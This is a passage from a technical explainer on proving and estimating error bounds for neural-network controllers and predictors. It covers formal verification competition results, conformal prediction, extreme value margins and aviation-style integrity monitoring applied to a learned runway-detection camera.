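Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, and software can prove statements about its output for every input in a given range. Most such proofs concern networks whose units output max(z, 0), which leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0). Its output is y = a + b, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

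The simplest method passes intervals through the layers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The two units can't both output 1, because they depend on the same x, but the method treats their intervals as independent.

Splitting the problem into cases tightens the result. If x is positive or zero, b is zero, and if x is negative, a is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

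Another way is to bound each unit by a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, a is never more than (x + 1)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives exactly 1, which proves the claim without splitting.

The best tools combine these ideas in a method called branch and bound. They calculate linear bounds, split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat. Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most branches early. The tools also search for counterexamples, since one is enough to refute the claim.

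The best-known test case is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and five outputs for turn advisories. Ten properties specify how the networks should behave over ranges of these inputs. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. Early tools took between seconds and days per case and never finished some. In 2026, three tools settled every case with a time limit of 116 seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

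### What verification tools can handle

The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table shows its results on seven groups of cases.

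| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs covered by each proof | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | All permitted states, 2 to 6 variables | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Ranges of 4 variables | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | Small ranges of 5 variables | 8 | 12 | 1 |
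| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | About 70,000 | Brightness changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image recognition with VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every case for a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the cases undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, which makes linear bounds looser. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but it also gave ten invalid answers elsewhere in the competition.

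The range of inputs matters at least as much. Proofs that cover every permitted state exist for small networks with a few inputs, but proofs for large image networks cover small changes to individual images. In the indoor recognition task, a typical proof covers camera movements of up to 0.01 mm in either direction along one axis. Covering one metre along that axis would take 50,000 such proofs, and they would apply to only one camera orientation in one unchanging room.

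Verification tools are software and can contain errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that separate software can check.

Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while real computers round every result. On a set of 50 cases about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one case was both proved and refuted. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001. Engineers who rely on a proof need to leave at least a small margin for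 rounding.

### Where the right answer is known

To prove an error bound, a verification tool needs a formula for the right answer as well as for the network. Some applications provide one, such as a learned database index, where a network predicts where a record is stored and the database holds the correct location. A tool can therefore check whether the prediction is ever wrong by more than a given number of places. The winning tool proved all 194 cases in a group that includes this task, with networks of up to 37 million parameters. In electrical grids, physical laws can play a similar role. A tool can check how badly a network's proposed power flows violate those laws and the operating limits, even without knowing the best solution.

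A network that copies an existing controller is also a favourable case. Engineers may train one because the original takes too long to run or needs too much memory. They can query the original as often as they like and get exact answers, so the training data contain no noise. They can often calculate its slope limit too, so they don't have to assume the main premise of the sampling argument. If the original consists of simple formulas, a verification tool can compare it with the network directly.

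The aircraft taxiing task in the table uses this kind of comparison, but there the formulas approximate the network rather than the reverse. Researchers divided the range of possible states into regions and wrote a linear formula for each. The tool then checked whether the network's output stayed within a fixed margin of the formula throughout each region. It proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. A proven margin bounds the worst-case difference between the two controllers, and engineers can treat that difference as a bounded disturbance in the feedback loop.

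A bound on copying error limits how far the network's output can differ from the original controller's for the inputs the network receives. It doesn't show that the original controller is safe or that those inputs are correct. A network like those for ACAS Xu takes the states of the aircraft as given, so if a sensor reports the wrong position for the other aircraft, the network may reproduce the original controller's advice perfectly and still give the wrong advice.

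No one has a formula that computes the true distance to the car in front from an arbitrary camera image. Researchers therefore prove weaker guarantees, most often that small changes to the pixels of a labeled image don't change the network's answer. This rules out some failures near that image but doesn't bound the error on a new image of a different street.

A second approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. In one of the competition's tasks, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. The network being tested estimates the distance from the image. Because the distance given to the generator is the correct answer, a tool can try to prove a limit on the error over a range of distances and surroundings. The winning tool proved the limit in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.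 The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera will also record other scenes.

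## What can test data guarantee when no useful maximum is known?

For a camera-based predictor on open roads, engineers usually have neither a slope limit they can trust nor a formula for the right answer. They do have test errors, but later errors can exceed the largest of these, so it is not a worst-case bound. If one hour of driving is much like another, the second hour is as likely as the first to contain the larger maximum. The chance that further driving produces a larger error than the one-hour test did is therefore 50 percent in the next hour and 99 percent over the next 99 hours.

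How far the record rises depends on the tail of the error distribution. In the car-following example, Gaussian errors exceed 0.84 m once an hour on average and 1.1 m once in 1,000 hours. The Student-t errors with the same standard deviation exceed 4.9 m and 49 m at those rates.

### The rule of three

Test data can limit how often errors exceed a fixed margin. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np reaches 3.0. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that

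p ≤ 3/n.

If the failure probability were above this limit, at least 95 percent of such tests would have produced at least one failure. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. If the test produces one failure, the 95 percent limit rises to 4.7/n.

An hour of car-following with 36,000 predictions and no exceedance gives a limit of 3/36,000, or 1 in 12,000 per prediction. That still allows three exceedances an hour. The limit also requires successive errors to be independent, which they often aren't. Engineers can avoid this problem by counting trips instead of predictions. If 300 trips pass without an exceedance, the limit is 1 percent of trips, even if errors within a trip are dependent. The trips must still be independent of each other and resemble future trips.

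### One failure in a billion hours

A target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would need more than eight years, during which no one could change the software. A system that only just met the target would fail this test 95 percent of the time.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about flight software at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait on average 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

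They also examined two ways around the problem, one of which is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In an experimental program they analysed, the trend predicted sufficient reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, coincident failures were much more common than independence predicts. Modest testing can't show whether failures are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours,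 hundreds of times as often as they would under independence. Even so, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no coincident failures.

Engineers can run a learned predictor on recorded drives at many times normal speed, but each recorded hour still counts only once as test data. They can also simulate as many new hours as they like, but the result then applies to the simulator's roads and sensors rather than real ones.

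Other authors agree about the limits of testing. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

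However, the billion-hour target usually applies to a whole system, and a predictor's exceedance does not necessarily cause an accident. To show that exceedances occur at most once in 1,000 hours, engineers need 3,000 hours of driving without an exceedance, which a small fleet can complete in weeks.

### Conformal prediction as an algorithm

The rule of three starts from a margin and limits how often errors exceed it. Conformal prediction starts from an acceptable probability α and finds a margin. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard procedure, which for prediction errors works as follows:

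1. Set aside n calibration examples that played no part in training, and record the size of the predictor's error on each.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α) and round it up to a whole number.
4. If k is at most n, set the bound b to the kth smallest error. Otherwise b is infinite.

For a new error e, this gives the one-step promise described earlier, P(|e| ≤ b) ≥ 1 − α.

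If the new case and the calibration examples are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The probability that it takes one of the first k places, and so stays within b, is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 999 examples and α = 1 percent, k is 990, so b is the tenth-largest calibration error.

For a one-in-a-million guarantee, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration examples to give a finite bound. With fewer, the bound is infinite, which Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* satisfies the guarantee but has no practical use. With exactly 999,999, the bound is the largest calibration error. The largest error in a test of n examples is therefore a valid bound only in the sense that the next error exceeds it with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

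This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, but engineers normally have only one calibration set. If the largest error in that set happens to be small, the true probability that a new error exceeds it may be above one in a million. If the n calibration errors are independent, the chance that this true probability is above x is (1 − x)ⁿ, the same expression as in the rule of three. Engineers therefore need about three million examples to be 95 percent confident that the true probability for their own bound is at most one in a million.

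At ten predictions a second, three million examples take 83 hours to collect, but they would not be independent. Jahanshahi and Chen solve this problem by treating each trip as one example, but a one-in-a-million guarantee for whole trips then requires at least 999,999 calibration trips. A 99 percent guarantee requires only 99, or 299 for 95 percent confidence that the calculated bound meets it.

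### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability is hard to preserve in a feedback loop. Engineers record errors while one controller drives the machine, calculate a margin from them, and build the margin into a new controller. The new controller takes the machine to different states, where the errors may be larger. Giving each whole trip a single score doesn't restore exchangeability, because the new trips differ from the old ones.

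*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the margin causes the failure. A machine's position x must never go below zero. In the controller's model, a command u moves the machine at velocity u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so every command moves it the wrong way. During calibration, the machine starts between 0 and 1 and the command is always −0.3, so the machine moves away from zero and every run is safe.

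In 90 percent of these runs, the model's velocity error never exceeds 1.34, so 1.34 becomes the margin. The new controller chooses a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which, according to its model, will keep the machine above zero despite an error of 1.34. The command actually drives the machine towards zero. The error is at least 2.5 from the start, well above the margin, and the machine crosses zero in the first third of every run.

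Few models are wrong about the direction of every command, but milder effects also invalidate the guarantee. In an earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes near. The predictor ignored this reaction, and the margin, about 0.54 in the simulation's units, was calibrated without it. The pedestrian's whole path was supposed to stay within this margin of the predicted path in 90 percent of runs, but it did so in almost none. This does not mean that the car hit the pedestrian in the other runs, because the unpredicted movement was away from the car.

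Their remedy is to change the margin gradually and allow for the effect of each change. Let r be the current margin, c the conformal bound from new runs with that margin, and κ a limit on how much the largest error can rise for each metre by which the margin changes. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ c + κ × |r′ − r|.

If c is below r and κ is less than 1, the smallest solution is r′ = (c + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, the margin r started at 8 m, c was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After five updates, the margin was about 1 m.

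In the pedestrian simulation, this method settled on a margin of about 0.78 and kept coverage at the 90 percent target throughout. Recalibrating without the extra term gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, but coverage recovered once the margin stopped changing. In the drone simulation, every method, including ordinary conformal prediction with a fixed margin, avoided all collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions. The gradual method's advantage was a smaller final margin, which let the drone fly more directly.

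The method needs a first controller that is already safe and a reliable value of κ. Engineers can derive κ from limits on how strongly the machine and its surroundings respond to a change in control, but the resulting value grows exponentially with the length of the run. They can instead estimate κ from data, but with less confidence. Either way, the method relies on an assumption about sensitivity, much like the slope limits needed for a worst-case bound.

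Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but without the extra term. They prove that the margins converge if the other agents' behaviour responds weakly enough to each change. Until then, each margin is valid for the behaviour that the previous controller produced. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, success rates were up to 9.6 percent higher than with other conformal methods.

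### Reweighting and adjusting during operation

If engineers know how the conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration data. For example, if night driving makes up 10 percent of the calibration examples but 30 percent of future driving, each night example should count three times and each daytime example 0.78 times. A new controller changes how often countless combinations of speed, position and camera image occur, and no one knows the right weights for them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies these unknown weights as the main practical obstacle, since errors in estimating them invalidate the guarantee. Such corrections are also needed when other agents start to behave differently for reasons of their own, a case that *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses.

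Adaptive methods make no assumption about the change and react to it afterwards. In a simple version, the controller raises its margin by η(1 − α) after each exceedance and lowers it by ηα after every other step, where η sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up all the changes over T steps gives

number of exceedances = αT + (final margin − initial margin)/η.

If the errors have some maximum, the margin has one too. The share of exceedances then approaches α over time, regardless of how the errors arise. With α = 1 percent, η = 1 m and a margin that rises by at most 3 m overall, an hour of driving contains at most 363 exceedances.

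However, the margin widens only after an exceedance, then shrinks until the next one. With a one-in-a-million target and the same η, it would shrink by a metre every 28 hours without an exceedance. The formula also allows all the exceedances to fall within one trip. The result is therefore a long-run average rather than a probability for the next trip, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally can't guarantee safety with a stated probability. The controller must also learn the true value soon after each prediction. It can easily do this for another car's next position, but often can't for the machine's own position.

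A long-run average is adequate where small violations do little harm. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) gives heating buildings and running chemical processes as examples. Li's controller combines a learned set of likely errors with a margin that it adjusts to hold the long-run violation rate at a target. It met the target in simulations of an electrical power converter.

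### Scenario sampling

Scenario sampling skips the separate margin. A planner draws N possible disturbances, from recordings or a simulator, and chooses the best plan that satisfies the safety limits for all of them. For convex problems with d adjustable quantities, a standard result is that

N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + d)

samples are enough to keep the probability of a violation below ε with confidence 1 − δ. With 20 adjustable quantities, 95 percent confidence and a one-in-a-million target, this comes to 46 million samples. If the only adjustable quantity is the margin, the answer is simply the largest sampled error, and the exact requirement is again about 3/ε. Li describes the computational cost at low violation probabilities as a key limitation.

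*Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (AIhub, 2022) describes a related method that divides a drone's possible states into regions. The method uses a finite number of wind observations to put upper and lower limits on the probability of moving between regions, without assuming that the wind is Gaussian. In simulation, the drone took a short, narrow route in weak turbulence and a longer route around the obstacles in strong turbulence. Like conformal prediction, these methods need samples that represent future conditions.

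### Extrapolating beyond the largest error

Extreme value theory can produce a finite one-in-a-million margin from far fewer than a million errors, in return for an assumption about the shape of the tail. Engineers choose a high threshold u and look only at the errors above it. For most common distributions, the sizes of these errors approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The probability of an error larger than y is then approximately

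P(|e| > y) ≈ p × [1 + ξ(y − u)/s]^(−1/ξ),

where p is the probability of exceeding the threshold, s sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail falls like a power with tail index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero the tail is exponential, and if it is negative the errors have a maximum. Engineers estimate s and ξ from the errors above the threshold, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed errors most probable. They then solve for the margin that errors exceed with probability ε:

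margin = u + (s/ξ) × [(p/ε)^ξ − 1].

In an hour of the Student-t errors from the car-following example, assumed to be independent, about 1 percent, or 360, are larger than 0.67 m. A good fit above this threshold has ξ = 1/3 and s = 0.233 m. The margin for a one-in-a-million exceedance is then 0.67 + 0.70 × (10,000^(1/3) − 1), or 15 m, which is correct for this distribution. Conformal prediction would need 28 times as much data to give any finite margin.

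However, 360 errors determine ξ only to within about 0.14 at 95 percent confidence. Over that range, the one-in-a-million margin varies from about 7 m to 34 m, and the one-in-a-billion margin from about 30 m to 880 m. Lowering the threshold would add data, but the Pareto formula fits errors near the centre of the distribution less well.

Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by combining extrapolation with conformal prediction. They use the upper end of a confidence interval for the margin instead of the best estimate. For an overall exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, they set the exceedance probability they extrapolate to and the chance that the interval fails at about 1 in 20,000 each, so that the two risks together stay within the target.

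Tests of the new method used simulated data, with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples and targets from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. In most of these combinations, the ordinary conformal bound was infinite. Simple extrapolation often gave margins that were too small, particularly with little data. With heavy-tailed noise and ideal underlying predictions, the most cautious version of the new method met the target in every case. With a neural network's predictions, it fell slightly short in one case, at 1 in 100,000. Its calculation was also unstable with very little data, failing in up to 85 percent of repetitions with 1,000 examples.

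The method's guarantee depends on the confidence interval being correct, and an interval from a fitted tail is only approximately correct. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic, meaning that it approaches the target as the calibration set grows, provided certain assumptions hold. By contrast, ordinary conformal prediction has an exact guarantee for any number of exchangeable examples.

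Pasche and colleagues also used the method to forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At the strictest target, an exceedance rate of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary bound was infinite, while the new one was finite and met the target. This is weak evidence about such rare events, because a bound that exactly met the target would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average during the test period and would have a 25 percent chance of never being exceeded.

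### Tests in simulated control systems

Ye and Tang applied extreme value margins to two simulated control systems. In one, a controller had to keep the temperature in the second of two chemical reactors below a limit, and the target was to exceed it in at most 0.1 percent of time steps. The disturbances followed a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. In the other, a wheeled robot had to pass an obstacle at a safe distance under disturbances with the same tail. The table compares margins based on a Gaussian tail with those based on a fitted Pareto tail.

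| Result | No margin | Gaussian margin | Extreme value margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: steps above the limit | 48% | 0.72% | 0.11% |
| Reactor: mean distance below the limit | not reported | 3.64 | 7.06 |
| Robot: runs that came too close | 100% | 32.3% | 3.0% |
| Robot: mean spare distance | −0.77 m | 0.02 m | 0.22 m |

In the reactor, the Gaussian margin allowed seven times the intended number of violations, while the extreme value margin came close to the target. The drawback of the extreme value margin was that the reactor ran about twice as far below its limit on average. With a less strict target of 1 percent, the violation rates were much closer, at 1.52 percent of steps with the Gaussian margin and 0.97 percent with the extreme value margin.

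The robot's 3.0 percent is the share of 300 runs with at least one violation, so it isn't directly comparable with the target of 0.1 percent per step. The robot without a margin had no information about the obstacle, so its 100 percent failure rate is a poor baseline.

A correction for clustered exceedances reduced the reactor's probability of any violation over 12 predicted steps from 1.2 to 0.15 percent, close to the target of 0.1 percent. For the robot, it reduced the failure rate from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a difference of one run.

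These experiments show that wrongly assuming a Gaussian tail can make a controller unsafe, but they are only a mild test of extrapolation. Ye and Tang calculated the reactor margins from 20,000 simulated errors, about 20 of which should lie beyond the 0.1 percent level, so an ordinary conformal bound would have been finite. The disturbances were also independent draws from a distribution with an exact power-law tail, as the theory requires, rather than the errors of a learned predictor.

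Heavy tails can also make it harder to learn the model on which a controller relies. Yang and Shin (2026), in *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study least-squares estimates of a stable linear system from one run of T steps. If the noise has a finite average pth power, for some p above 2, they prove that the error in the estimated model shrinks at least as fast as

T^(−1/2 + 1/p),

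apart from logarithmic factors. Under Gaussian noise, halving the error takes about four times as much data. With p = 4, the proven rate requires 16 times as much, and for Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, where p can be anything below 3, slightly more than 64 times. These are upper limits, so least squares may do better in practice. Estimators designed to resist extreme values can recover the faster rate if the average fourth power is finite, though Yang and Shin note that these need several separate runs or conditions that are hard to ensure.

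### New kinds of failure

Extrapolation extends a pattern in the recorded errors, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that the recordings don't contain. In the earlier example, an hour of testing would probably miss a one-in-a-million error of 200 m. If the predictor's other errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, an accurate fit to them would give a one-in-a-billion margin of about 1.2 m, but the predictor would exceed that margin roughly once every 28 hours.

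The backwards-facing pickup in Phoenix was a failure of this kind. Thousands of hours of small errors in predicting ordinary vehicles contain no information about how badly the software would mispredict a truck towed at an angle. Changes in conditions cause the same difficulty. Pasche and colleagues left out all river data after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution. They could do so because the shift had already happened, whereas a car on the road has to rely on a margin that engineers calculated before any such change.

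## How does aviation bound position errors, and can learned vision meet that standard?

Throughout a flight, aircraft that navigate by satellite recalculate a bound on their position error from current measurements, rather than relying on a margin fixed before take-off. This bound, called the protection level, holds with a stated probability even if one of the measurements has a large, undetected error.

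### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy describes ordinary errors, and aviation usually states it as the distance within which 95 percent of position errors fall. Integrity concerns large errors that go unreported. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a system either operates correctly or shows as unavailable once it is faulty. Aviation specifies the two separately because they protect against different things. If a navigation system visibly fails while an aircraft descends through cloud, the pilots can switch to another instrument or abandon the approach. They won't know to do either if the displayed position is 100 m wrong but looks normal.

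The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can safely tolerate. For satellite-guided approaches in which the pilots need not see the runway until they are 200 feet (61 m) up, the vertical alert limit is 35 m. If the error exceeds the alert limit while the system's own checks pass, the result is hazardously misleading information. Integrity risk is the probability of this combination:

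P(|error| > alert limit and the checks pass).

*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study of satellite navigation, allows a total integrity risk of one in ten million per approach, nearly all of it for vertical errors. An undetected vertical error counts in full towards this risk at 36 m and not at all at 34 m. A detected error of any size reduces only availability, the share of time the system is usable.

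A protection level is therefore a high-probability bound, not a worst-case bound over everything that could happen. But for each kind of fault on an agreed list, the calculation assumes the fault has the worst direction and size that could escape detection.

### How a receiver checks itself

A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite and solves for its three coordinates and its clock error. These four unknowns require at least four satellites. With only four, a wrong measurement produces a wrong position that fits all the data perfectly. Each additional satellite provides a check, and receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is the standard way to use these checks.

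Suppose an aircraft estimates a single unknown, its height, by averaging three independent measurements, each with Gaussian noise and a standard deviation of 1 m. Each measurement also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, which can add an error of any size. The designers allow an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same probability of a false alarm.

1. **Residual test.** The system subtracts the average from each measurement, squares the three differences (the residuals), adds them up and takes the square root. Without a fault, the result exceeds 4.8 m once in 100,000 times, so the system raises an alarm above 4.8 m.
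2. **Fault hypotheses.** The designers list the faults to guard against. Here the list consists of a fault in any one of the three measurements, which has a probability of 3 in 10,000.
3. **Risk budget.** They assign half of the integrity risk to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults. Dividing 5 in a million by 3 in 10,000 shows that the test may miss a dangerous fault 1.7 percent of the time.
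4. **Worst undetected fault.** A fault of size f shifts the average by f/3 and contributes 0.82f to the test result. The test misses a fault of 8.4 m with a probability of 1.7 percent, and such a fault shifts the average by 2.8 m.
5. **Protection level.** Noise in the average exceeds 2.6 m with a probability of 5 in a million. Adding 2.6 m and 2.8 m gives a protection level of 5.4 m.
6. **Decision.** With an alert limit of 10 m, the aircraft may use the measurement. With an alert limit of 5 m, the system declares itself unavailable, although its error is probably less than a metre.

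A real receiver follows the same steps, except that faults in two satellites may produce the same residual but shift the position by different amounts. Engineers call the ratio of position error to residual the slope of a fault, and the protection level uses the steepest slope on the list.

### Why the list of faults has to be limited

If all three height measurements are wrong by the same 100 m, the average is wrong by 100 m and the residuals don't change. The same is true for a shared error of any size, so no finite bound covers every possible combination of faults. Bruvik and colleagues note more generally that some combinations of measurement errors look exactly like a change of position. The designers must therefore leave some combinations off the list, and the total probability of those left off must fit within the risk budget.

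In the example, if faults are independent, two measurements fail together 3 times in 100 million, which is negligible compared with a budget of 1 in 100,000. Guarding against pairs anyway would raise the protection level to 8.2 m, because two equal faults shift the average twice as far for the same residual. But if a common cause made all three measurements fail together once in 50,000 flights, that alone would exceed the budget, and no protection level would exist.

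A single cause can produce errors for several satellites at once. Yan and colleagues report that in 2002 a wrong correction for the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that delays radio signals, caused errors of up to 16 m in the measured distances to several GPS satellites over several days. A newer version of the method, advanced RAIM, covers simultaneous faults and uses more than one constellation, such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. Yan and colleagues assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 per approach to a fault in any one satellite and 1 in 10,000 to a fault affecting a whole constellation.

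### Overbounding

The example assumed that ordinary noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation. Satellite errors often don't fit this assumption, so engineers replace their distribution with a simpler, deliberately pessimistic one called an overbound. For errors centred on zero, a distribution is an overbound if, for any distance in either direction, errors beyond that distance are at least as probable as under the real distribution. The usual choice is a Gaussian with an inflated standard deviation, partly because navigation systems can broadcast little detail about their errors to users.

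An overbound must stay valid when the receiver combines measurements from many satellites into one position. DeCleene proved in 2000 that it does if the real error distribution and the overbound are both symmetric with a single peak, according to *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Later methods handle biased or lopsided errors with two overbounds, one shifted to each side. All of these results require the errors of different satellites to be independent.

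Yan and colleagues measured the errors in the orbits and clock times that satellites broadcast, by comparing the broadcast values with more precise ones calculated afterwards. The data cover 30 GPS and 24 Galileo satellites from 2020 to 2022.

| Satellite | Standard deviation of errors | Standard deviation of Gaussian overbound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS SVN46 | 0.46 m | 0.82 m | 1.8 |
| GPS SVN63 | 0.46 m | 3.49 m | 7.5 |
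| Galileo GSAT0206 | 0.28 m | 5.35 m | 19 |
| Average, GPS | 0.51 m | 1.67 m | 3.3 |
| Average, Galileo | 0.36 m | 5.58 m | 16 |

Like the two car-following predictors, the first two satellites have the same standard deviation, but SVN63 needs an overbound four times as wide because its errors reached 15 m. Galileo satellites are usually more accurate than GPS satellites, but their errors have heavier tails. The largest error of GSAT0206 was 26 m, or 94 standard deviations. For a probability of one in ten million, a Gaussian with this satellite's measured standard deviation would give a margin of 1.5 m, while the overbound gives 28 m. Treating a 26 m error as a fault rather than noise would mean counting it in the fault probabilities instead.

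Yan and colleagues simulated a day of navigation at 288 places around the world to see how the overbounds affect availability. With Gaussian overbounds, adding Galileo to GPS reduced the share of cases in which the system was usable at the 35 m alert limit from 86 to 54 percent, even though a second constellation provides more checks. The wide Galileo overbounds had inflated the protection levels. Earlier studies had predicted worldwide coverage from the two constellations, but at least one assumed a Galileo overbound of only 0.96 m.

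A more detailed overbound recovers most of the loss. It combines a narrow Gaussian for most errors with a wide one for the rest. This made the system usable in 95 percent of cases with GPS alone and in over 92 percent with both constellations, which is still too little for a dependable service. With both constellations, the approach was available 99.5 percent of the time in less than 4 percent of the world.

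None of the methods produced hazardously misleading information in the simulation. This is weak evidence of integrity, because the simulation had only 41,472 cases, while the target was one in ten million, and it drew the satellite errors from the same data used to determine the overbounds.

Li and colleagues bound small errors with a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t distribution with 1 degree of freedom, because it has a sharp central peak. They switch to a Gaussian for large errors because the Cauchy distribution's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. In a test on an hour of satellite data from Hong Kong, where buildings reflect the signals, the average vertical protection level was 48 percent lower than with an established Gaussian method and 21 percent lower than with an earlier non-Gaussian one. All three methods bounded every position error, the largest of which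 was 2.9 m.

The protection levels were for a risk of one in a billion, but Li and colleagues fitted the overbound to 4,562 errors. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on assuming that errors beyond the largest one observed follow a Gaussian. Extreme value methods extrapolate similarly, but Li and colleagues assume a thinner tail.

### A camera that finds the runway

Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus are adapting RAIM to a learned vision system for landing. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image. For each corner, a network outputs a position in the image and a standard deviation in each direction. Software can then calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from these image positions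 and the corners' known locations on the ground.

The corners take the place of satellites. They provide eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation, so the software can check whether the coordinates are consistent. It uses the estimated position and orientation to calculate where the corners should appear, compares the result with the network's output, and rejects the image if the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties.

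On 1,261 validation images, the networks' average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. The predicted Gaussian uncertainties matched the actual errors well but were slightly too small, so Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. They justify the Gaussian partly by the central limit theorem, which doesn't determine the shape of the far tail, and 1,261 images are too few to measure it.

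In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position would make the corners appear as the network had reported them, so the check rejected the image. Valentin and colleagues then introduced the same 184 m error into all the validation images, and the check's results were clearly separated from those for normal images. They also report that the check works less well the more correlated the errors at different corners are, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors at all.

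### Protection levels for the landing camera

Rejecting inconsistent images doesn't limit the errors that remain in the accepted ones. Bruvik and colleagues added this limit in August 2026, with protection levels for all three position coordinates and all three angles. Each one has the same two parts as in the height example:

protection level = steepest slope × largest fault likely to pass the test + k × σ.

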